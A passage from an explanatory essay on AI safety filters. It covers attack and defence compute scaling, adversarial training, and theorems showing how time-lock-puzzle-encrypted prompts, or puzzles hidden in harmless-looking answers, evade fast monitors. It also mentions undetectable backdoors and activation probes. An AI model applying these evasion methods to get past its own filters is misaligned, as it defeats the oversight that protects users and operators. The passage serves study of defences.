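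Attackers can also try to make the model reason less. One prompt designed to do this worked well against o1-mini but much less well against o1-preview. A monitor could look for unusually short reasoning, since measuring its length takes almost no compute.

Later work suggests that the benefit depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that smaller open models also resisted prompt injections better when they reasoned for longer. But longer reasoning made the models less secure if attackers could read it, since every additional step can reveal something or go wrong. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, models that are already robust would gain the most, and extra reasoning would be a poor substitute for safety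 training.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when both attacker and defender get more compute. Most of the models, which ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, were classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review is positive. The attacks used software to search for a short string of text that changed the classifier's decision when added to an input.

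Larger classifiers were not consistently harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, the same attack became more successful when the model was scaled up from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

Extra compute for the attacker had a much steadier effect. If r is the attack's success rate and A is the compute spent on it, the results roughly follow

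r / (1 − r) = c × A^a,

where c and a are constants for each model and task. Suppose a is 1 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Ten times as much compute then raises the odds of success tenfold, from 1 in 49 to 10 in 49, which is a success rate of about 17%. In 2026, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reported results in line with both findings, from jailbreak tests on language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. More attack compute predictably helped, while the benefit of a larger model varied with the type of attack.

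Howe and colleagues defended the classifiers with *adversarial training*. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added the resulting examples to its training data and trained it again. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute, because each round took longer.

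To compare the two sides, the researchers asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. If D is the defender's training compute, the relationship is roughly

A = k × D^s.

If the exponent s were 1, the attacker would have to double its compute whenever the defender did to maintain a 2% success rate. For every model size studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple its compute to double the amount the attacker needs. If both sides quadrupled their compute, the attacker would have twice what it needed for a 2% success rate, so it would succeed more often. At any fixed model size, equal growth in compute therefore favours the attacker.

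For the same amount of training compute, larger models took more compute to attack, partly because every attempt requires running the model. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But they count only adversarial training as defence compute. Running a larger classifier on all traffic also takes more compute, so even if the trend continues, a defender with a high volume of harmless messages might not have enough compute to run a model large enough to give it the advantage.

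The exponent describes how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not which is larger. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender had therefore used as much compute as ten attacks, each of which targets a single email. For a model with 11.6 billion parameters, one attack takes about two minutes on a processor running 200 trillion operations a second, which costs roughly 6 cents at $2 an hour.

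Six cents is thousands of times what the Storm network's pharmacy advertisements earned per message, so a spammer could not afford a separate search for each email. The same amount would be trivial for somebody who wants one dangerous answer from a chatbot. A spammer could spread the cost if one string worked on many emails, but the researchers searched for a new string each time. Their most powerful attack also used the classifier's internal calculations, which outsiders normally can't see.

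Adversarial training works best against attacks like the ones in the training data. Classifiers trained on adversarial strings at the end of a text also resisted a weaker attack in the same position. When the attacker moved the string to a point 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model size gave reliable protection. Moving the string there is a much smaller change than inventing a new kind of attack, yet it removed most of the protection the defender had gained from the compute spent on training.

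## Theorems on filters weaker than the model they guard

A theorem can cover every monitor within a given compute budget, including ones nobody has built, while experiments can only test particular monitors against particular attacks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can stop the harmful prompts and still let ordinary ones through. (A filter is a classifier that blocks what it flags.) The proof uses a model built for the purpose, so it doesn't establish that today's chatbots have this weakness. It does show which premises the weakness depends on, and operators can change some of them.

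### Messages that take time to open

A *time-lock puzzle* hides a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get a number n, then picks a starting number r and a number of steps t. The key to the message is the result of squaring r t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

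key = r^(2^t) mod n.

As far as anyone knows, a person without p and q has to do all t squarings. The sender knows p and q, so they can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, let n be 7 × 11 = 77, r be 2 and t be 10. Squaring 2 ten times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the key is 16. The sender knows that (7 − 1)(11 − 1) is 60, and that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The key is therefore 2^4, or 16, which takes two squarings instead of ten. With a 2,048-bit n and a billion steps, the sender needs about 3,000 multiplications and everyone else needs a billion.

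Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. By contrast, spammers could split the puzzles proposed for email postage among many machines. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut, but nobody has found one in decades of work. A large quantum computer could find p and q, but newer puzzles use mathematics that may resist such machines.

### The theorem on prompt filters

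The proof relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a simple model imitates ordinary users by turning random bits into prompts. The attacker replaces those bits with an encrypted harmful request and a time-lock puzzle that contains the key. Until somebody solves the puzzle, the replacement bits look random, so the prompt looks like an ordinary one.

A specially built model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't recognise the prompt as harmful. If it could, it could also tell the puzzle from random bits, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure. On ordinary prompts, the model almost always behaves like the one it was built from, because random bits rarely decode to a harmful request.

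The theorem covers filters that are much faster than the model, meaning they take far fewer than t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model can do per token and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion, t^ε is a million for an ε of 0.5 and about 63 billion for an ε of 0.9. A filter that always uses 1% of the model's steps would take 10 billion. As t grows, 1% of t eventually exceeds t^ε for any ε below 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that uses a fixed percentage of the model's steps. Such a filter would probably still fail if opening the puzzle takes time in proportion to t, as cryptographers generally assume, but that assumption is stronger than the one in the proof.

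The theorem also doesn't establish whether any particular model is vulnerable. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the proof wraps a new, malicious model around the original one, so it doesn't apply to attacks on a fixed, honestly trained model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model. This is a good argument against relying on filters to regulate models that outsiders can't inspect, but it is weaker when a company filters its own model.

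The 2026 paper also concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which doesn't cover operators who can read their model's internals. Even equal spending might not be enough, since Marinov and Fitzgerald note that attackers might fool a filter as powerful as the model.

Outside the theorem's artificial setting, researchers have used the gap between filter and model to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

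### The theorem on output filters

A second theorem concerns filters that read both the prompt and the answer. The model hides a puzzle in an answer that looks harmless, and the harm comes later, when somebody solves the puzzle. No efficient filter can tell such an answer from an ordinary one, even if the filter uses more compute than the model. The model can make the puzzle quickly because it knows the primes used to build it.

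The result therefore depends on the user being able to spend more computing time on an answer than the filter can. If the filter has one second per answer and a user spends a day on one, the user has 86,400 times as long. Glukhov and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2024, in which the model encrypts its answer with a key the user knows. Ball and colleagues' version needs no shared secret.

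The two theorems have different assumptions:

| | Prompt filters | Output filters |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The prompt | The prompt and the answer |
| The filter's compute | Much less than the model's | Possibly more than the model's, but much less than opening the puzzle takes |
| The model | Built to find and open hidden puzzles | Built to hide puzzles in its answers |
| What counts as harmful | Any definition, if harmful requests are rare among possible messages | Effects that nobody can quickly work out from the text |
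| What must get through | Varied ordinary prompts | Varied ordinary answers |
| Unproven assumption | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | The same |

The assumption about harm excludes many practical cases. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognise as harmful than their example, a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

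### What if the filter can read activations?

The prompt theorem assumes that the filter reads only text. An activation probe also reads the numbers the model computes internally. The model must decode a hidden request before obeying it, so the probe may find the request's meaning in those numbers without solving the puzzle. This is an inference from the structure of the proof, but it fits the finding, cited by Google's researchers, that probes are a strong defence against ciphers. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals.

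The probe can detect the request only after the model has decoded it, so the operator has to pay for that decoding. A regulator or customer without access to the activations can't use this defence.

Access to the internals is no guarantee if the developer is malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant backdoors, or hidden triggers, that no efficient test can detect, as Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) recount in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*

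### What if it can wait for the answer?

A prompt filter has to decide before the model answers, while an exchange classifier, such as Anthropic's, checks the answer as the model writes it. If the model responds to a hidden request in plain language, the classifier can read the response without decoding the request. Ball and colleagues treat output filtering as a separate and potentially easier problem.

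The price is the extra compute for checking answers, and users may see part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it.

An attacker could also ask for a disguised answer. The output theorem is then relevant only if the disguise looks like ordinary text, because a classifier can flag an obvious cipher even when it can't decode it.

### What if it may block harmless prompts?

A filter that blocks everything it can't read would stop visible ciphers, but not the prompts in the proof, which look like ordinary writing. Ball and colleagues point out that their construction defeats any filter that looks for suspicious text.

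Blocking unreadable text would also affect programmers who paste in encoded files and people who write in languages the filter doesn't know. If the filter couldn't read 0.2% of harmless messages, a service that receives a billion of them a day would refuse two million. The service could instead send unreadable messages to a weaker model that can't decode them either, much as Anthropic diverts suspicious requests from Fable 5. This option is an inference, and it would fail if the weaker model could decode more than the filter.

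A filter could also paraphrase every prompt, so that the exact choice of words can no longer carry hidden bits. Ball and colleagues proved that this can fail too, if there is a *watermark* (a hidden statistical pattern in text) that survives the kinds of edits the filter makes. No known watermark survives every edit, so a thorough enough rewrite might work. But rewriting a prompt takes far more compute than scoring it, and small changes can alter the meaning of legal text or code.

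The proof also assumes that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle. A customer-service bot that accepts only 256 fixed questions lets an attacker send only 8 bits per message, so a 2,048-bit number would take 256 messages. Restricting prompts this way therefore avoids the theorem, but it stops users from asking whatever they like.

### What if the model won't do the work?

The special model searches every prompt for a puzzle and follows whatever instructions it finds. An ordinary model doesn't do this, so the attacker has to tell it what to do, probably in words that the filter can read. The model also has to carry out the instructions correctly. If it gets each of 1,000 steps right 99.9% of the time, it completes all of them correctly only 37% of the time. Simpler disguises need fewer steps, but they are easier for a filter to undo.

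A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests even after decoding them, as OpenAI has tried to do with GPT-6 Astra, but the model will then refuse some additional harmless requests. The operator can also limit how long the model works on a suspicious prompt, but this makes the model less useful to people with difficult but legitimate problems.

Account bans help because a real attacker has to experiment, whereas the attacker in the proof already knows exactly what the model will do. To use bans, the operator has to keep records of users' behaviour, and will sometimes ban innocent people. The effect of bans on the theorem is an inference, since Ball and colleagues consider only single prompts, without accounts.

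### Why robust training is harder than attacking

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the attacker's problem with the defender's for small input changes, such as slightly altered pixels, that change a neural network's decision. Its results do not require any special relationship between a filter and a model.

Theorists group problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. If a lock has 20 on-off switches, it may be easy to test whether one setting opens it, but there are about a million settings to try. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most theorists believe none exists.

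The attacker's question has this form. For a classifier f and an input x,

is there an x′ close to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

Anyone can check a proposed x′ by running the classifier on it, but finding one is NP-hard in general.

The defender wants to choose the network's parameters, θ, so that no such x′ exists:

is there a θ such that f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) for every x′ close to x?

Even checking one θ now means ruling out every possible attack. If the defender and the attacker each have 20 switches, an attacker using brute force tries up to about a million settings, while the defender tries up to about a trillion combinations of both sides' settings. Problems of deciding whether some choice works against every reply belong to a class called *Σ2P*, one level above NP. Theorists believe that the hardest of them would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Marro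 and Lombardi proved that robust training is among these hardest problems, even if the network has to be robust around only one input.

### Defences that compute after the input arrives

The attacker's problem becomes harder than the defender's if the defender tests each input after receiving it. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack searches for a small change to the input that would alter the decision. If it finds one, it flags the input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Suppose an attacker has turned x into a nearby x′ with a different label. Because x is close to x′, an exact search around x′ will find a change of label, and the defence will flag x′. Running this defence is NP-hard, but fooling it with a larger change is a Σ2P problem.

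Exact searches take a lot of computation. Testing about 2,300 images from each of two collections on nine small networks per collection took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour per image per network, even though the largest network had only about 80,000 parameters. Counter-Attack also protects only against small changes, so it doesn't cover someone who rewrites a forbidden request as a story, which changes nearly every word.

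Gluch and Goldwasser have studied a related choice between *detection* (flagging a malicious input) and *mitigation* (giving a correct answer anyway). In a classification task, every input has one correct label, so when two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and a defender can use such disagreements to flag attacks. A question to a generative model can have many correct answers, so disagreement doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

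Gluch and colleagues built a generative task in which each correct answer continues a long calculation that can't be split among processors. The attacker keeps feeding a model's answers back as new questions until the questions require more steps than its training covered. Encryption hides how far the calculation has gone, so the defender can't recognise the difficult question. But a defender that does extra work after receiving the question can continue the calculation without decrypting it. If training took a trillion steps, continuing the calculation takes roughly a million more, not counting the overhead of working on encrypted data.

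The result supports the experimental finding that longer reasoning can make a model more robust, although the defence in the proof is a separate calculation, not a model that reasons for longer. The result is less useful for blocking dangerous requests, because the safe response to someone who wants a weapon is a refusal, and the system still has to recognise the request to refuse it.

Gluch and colleagues proved a more general result for classification when one side has S units of compute and the other has far fewer than √S. For any task that a computer can learn within these limits, there is either one attack that fools all such weaker defenders without their noticing, or one defence that holds against all such weaker attackers. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for a given task. The required gap is also extreme. If S is a trillion, √S is a million, so the stronger side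 has more than a million times as much compute as the weaker one, whereas a monitor with 1% overhead has a hundredth of the guarded model's compute.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness means that no known method is fast on every instance, but most instances may still be easy. Marro and Lombardi found this in their tests, where a set of standard attacks without any guarantee took about eight hours on one desktop computer, or less than a second per image and network. The changes these attacks found were on average only 2% to 5% larger than the smallest possible. NP-hardness therefore gives a defender little protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best attack, or one that works on every classifier.

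The Σ2P result doesn't mean that robust training always fails. Marro and Lombardi argue that the difference in complexity between attack and robust training probably matters in practice, because existing software finds similar logic problems one level above NP much harder than NP problems, and because researchers have repeatedly broken new defences. That is reasonable evidence, but other factors could also explain the broken defences, such as an attacker being able to concentrate on one input while a defender has to protect many.

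Cryptography needs more than worst-case hardness. Randomly chosen puzzles must be hard to solve, because a cipher that is secure for only a few unusual keys is useless. Ball and colleagues' theorem therefore combines a worst-case model with randomly chosen puzzles. Once somebody has built the special model, nearly every hidden prompt is undetectable to a much faster filter. The theorem does not estimate how often ordinary training produces such models, or how much work it takes to attack a model that arose that way. Measurements of how attack success grows with compute are a better guide to the work required.

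Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked at typical behaviour by testing filters with different compute budgets on a range of current language models. The prompts sought harmful answers, some of them about cybersecurity. More filtering compute reduced the rate of harmful answers, but for every model and type of filter the rate levelled off above zero. This plateau is consistent with the theorems but doesn't confirm them, because a filter can stop improving for other reasons, such as poor training data or an unclear definition of harm.
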